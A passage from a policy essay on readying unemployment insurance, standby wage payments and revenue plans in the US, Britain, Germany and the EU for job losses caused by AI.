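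That clause would have given Congress in advance what it could not get in March 2020, benefits that fully replaced lost wages without paying many people more than they had earned. But AI-driven job losses are neither a disaster nor a health emergency, so they would not have triggered the benefit. The higher rate would also have been ready to use only if every state had programmed and tested it beforehand.

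CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) notes that many other recent bills on AI and jobs concern training. Training takes months to organise and does not replace lost wages in the meantime, so these bills do little to help a government respond quickly.

Blake thought Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled the Senate. Democrats have since won both houses in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale sets out in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). A bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Wyden would also have to reintroduce his bill, because bills that have not become law expire when the present Congress ends in early January.

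### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Britain has better data than it had in 2020, but ministers have not replaced furlough, which closed in 2021, with a permanent wage-support scheme. In January 2026 the government announced an AI and Future of Work Unit to monitor AI's effect on jobs and advise on policy. Like the similar tracking unit in Anthropic's plan, it can warn ministers but cannot make payments.

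Since April 2026 HMRC, the tax authority, has supplemented its payroll data with quarterly digital reports from self-employed people and landlords whose income from those sources exceeds £50,000. These reports help with a gap in its records that delayed support for many self-employed people in 2020 or excluded them from it. But HMRC uses past tax returns to decide who must report, so a graduate who starts freelancing because no firm will hire her would still be missing from the records at first.

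Germany has laws for permanent job losses as well as temporary ones. Under transfer short-time work, employees whose jobs are being permanently cut can move to a special company for up to 12 months while they look for new work. The Federal Employment Agency pays them 60% of their lost net wage, or 67% if they have children. Since April 2024 it has also paid a training allowance at the same rates when structural change threatens jobs and a firm retrains its staff instead of dismissing them. At least 20% of the workforce must need the training, or 10% in firms with fewer than 250 employees.

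These programmes are always open, so Germany needs no new law or trigger to use them in an AI shock. They protect people who already have an employer, and the training allowance requires an employer that wants to keep the worker. They would not help a young person who cannot find work because of a hiring freeze.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, calls for a protected line for AI-driven labour adjustment in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It argues that the change is structural and unlikely to arrive as sudden mass redundancy. If so, a standing programme would be more useful than an emergency one. The EU already has a fund for displaced workers, but member states can normally apply only when at least 200 people have lost their jobs, so a hiring freeze alone would not qualify.

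| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extended Benefits (US) | Law since 1970, off in every state |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance (US) | Closed to new groups of workers since July 2022 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (US) | Bill, introduced in October 2026 |
| UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act (US) | Bill, introduced in July 2025 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act (US), on measurement | Bill, introduced in 2025 |
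| Short-time work, transfer short-time work and the training allowance (Germany) | Law, in use |
| AI labour adjustment in the EU budget | Proposal |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, GovAI, Marinescu and Litan plans | Proposals |

The measures in force all either predate the current concern about AI or serve a wider purpose. None of the American AI-specific plans to support displaced workers is law.

### The case for repairing unemployment insurance first

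Many experts on unemployment insurance would rather spend the available money and political effort on the existing system. In a brief reviewing the failures of 2020, Evermore argues that the country should prepare for downturns of every kind instead of trying to design better emergency responses. Evermore considers it necessary to pass the repairs that national commissions have recommended since 1980.

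Evermore would also restore the Employment Service, a public network that has helped people find jobs since 1933. State agencies already collect detailed information on wages and growing industries, which employers use more than job seekers do. A laid-off worker could meet the next day with an adviser who has that information. Like the trained investigators that Britain lacked, advisers take time to hire and train, so they need to be in place before an AI shock, and they would have useful work in the meantime.

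*A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, recommends larger and longer benefits, wider eligibility and better data for workers who lose a job for any reason. It warns that defining who qualifies for a stand-alone AI programme and getting it enough resources would be difficult, and that Congress might fail to renew it. Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in this way. In a May 2026 discussion, the institute's economists went further and argued that blaming AI for unemployment and inequality distracts from employers' power. On that view, stronger unions and low unemployment would protect workers better than any AI policy.

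The simplest argument for unemployment insurance (UI) is that it pays whoever loses a job, and nobody knows whom AI will hurt. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, an essay by Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab, uses radiologists as an example. A decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as one, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A wage subsidy for radiologists would have gone to people who did not need it. Gimbel thinks lawmakers could make the same mistake with young workers, who may adapt more easily than people in mid-career.

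I find no good reply to that last point in any of the AI-specific plans.

The repairs would also help people today, whatever the chance of an AI shock, because most unemployed Americans receive no state benefits.

Repair alone would not prepare the system for a surge, though. In 2020, states with modernised systems launched the federal top-up no faster than the others. A repaired system also needs dormant rules, practice and staff to call on, which cost far less than permanent benefits. Paying all 1.9 million long-term unemployed people $400 a week through UI would cost about $40bn a year, compared with a few hundred million dollars a year for standby capacity in the earlier worked example. Standby capacity is not a substitute for permanent benefits, but a legislature that rejects the benefits could still fund it.

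UI also does a poor job of covering people with no recent job. Equitable Growth notes that new entrants to the workforce, including recent graduates, are shut out of most benefits, and calls this a clear problem to fix before the next disruption, whatever the cause. Its separate brief on UI and AI adds that UI alone would not be enough because benefits replace a low share of wages and last only a short time. A reader of Gimbel's essay argued that if AI eliminated most jobs, UI would have to drop its time limit, job-search rule and work-history rule, which would make it a universal basic income.

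The conservative American Enterprise Institute objects that Wyden is using fear of AI to revive Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) permanently. It cites PUA's high rate of improper payments, a Colorado report that 75% of claims were fraudulent, and more than $200bn lost across the temporary federal programmes. The objection is relevant because Wyden's allowance would serve many of the same people, whose earnings are hard to check. A partial answer is that states launched PUA in weeks, and many took applicants at their word. A permanent allowance could start small, verify identities first and keep its investigators through quiet years, though it would still probably have a higher error rate than ordinary unemployment insurance.

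Solon and Gramm, writing for the Hudson Institute, argue that past programmes for people changing jobs did little for them and could leave millions idle. The record on retraining partly supports them. Anthropic's review finds mixed evidence for traditional government retraining and better results for short courses tied to particular employers. Wage insurance raised employment in an American study but did less well in Canada and Germany. Replacing lost income is a different aim, and there is much stronger evidence, from 2020, that it kept families spending.

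### Plans that excuse inaction

A standby plan can also give politicians a reason to do nothing else. A minister asked about graduates who cannot find work can point to a programme that will start when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Britain's pandemic planning shows the risk, since the government did not finish acting on most of the lessons from its 2016 influenza exercise. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the pace of AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

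The danger is greatest when a plan costs nothing until it starts, because nobody notices whether it works. Publishing the results of a yearly trial payment would expose an agency that was not ready. A legislature can also fund the repairs and the standby system in the same act, so that neither becomes an excuse for delaying the other. The opposite risk is refusing every smaller step until comprehensive UI reform passes. Campaigners have sought that reform since 1980, so a government that waited for it would have spent 46 years unprepared.

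### Thresholds without an owner

A threshold in a policy paper does not trigger a response by itself. The tracking unit Anthropic proposes would flag the signals that should lead to one, but Anthropic compares the unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president and cannot spend money. Someone else would have to decide that Tier 2 had begun. If unemployment reached 9.6% while labor force participation fell, officials could argue for months over whether that counted as "about 10%", and each department could wait for another to act first.

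Extended Benefits avoids the argument over whether to start payments because a formula triggers them. A new law could also use a formula and make one official responsible. For instance, the labour secretary could have 14 days to order payments after a published figure crosses the threshold, and payments could begin automatically if the secretary did not act. The secretary would also report each year on whether the system had passed its test. An automatic start would limit discretion, which reduces the risk of abuse that comes with emergency powers, but it would also cause more false alarms.

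Finding an owner is harder for proposals that have no bill. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce may help. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former speaker of the House. The commission plans to spend about a year writing policy playbooks for several possible AI futures. A playbook with support from both parties would make a quick vote more likely, but a future Congress could still ignore it.

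### When the jobs do not return

A lasting loss of work is the hardest case for standby capacity, because governments design it to switch off again. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider scenarios that include permanent job loss and argue that the right policy depends on the pace of disruption. Anthropic warns that some of its own early measures could do harm in a lasting restructuring, because they tie income more closely to employment just when a society may need to loosen that link. Tax credits for keeping staff may be one example. They can keep people employed until demand for their work returns, but if it does not return, the credits pay firms to postpone a change that workers will still face.

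An AI shock would also reduce the tax revenue available to fund payments. Taxes on labour raise about two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND. If labour income fell by a tenth, those taxes fell in proportion and nothing replaced them, revenue would drop by almost 7%, or more than $300bn a year on revenue of about $5tn. A government could borrow through a short emergency, so the lost revenue would not delay the first payment, but it would limit how long payments could last.

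*A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025), by an individual campaigner, would also prepare the revenue in advance. Congress could pass a tax on corporate equity now and collect it only if an index of job disruption showed that AI had displaced many workers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) opposes such a dedicated fund and prefers simple rules that do not single out an industry or a cause of change. These rules are better for benefits, because a government has to judge each worker's case separately. The argument for them is weaker for taxes, because a tax on profits or capital gains would raise more if AI companies prospered, and no one would have to prove how AI had affected anyone's job.

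Permanent programmes would suit a lasting shock better than emergency ones, but a government will not know at the start which kind of shock it faces. Standby payments can cover the first months of either. The law creating them could require the legislature to vote on what follows by a set date, perhaps 12 months after payments begin, and keep payments going at a common flat rate until it votes. That default would protect people from a sudden cut-off like the one Americans faced in July 2020, but it would also give opponents of the benefit a reason to vote against creating it.
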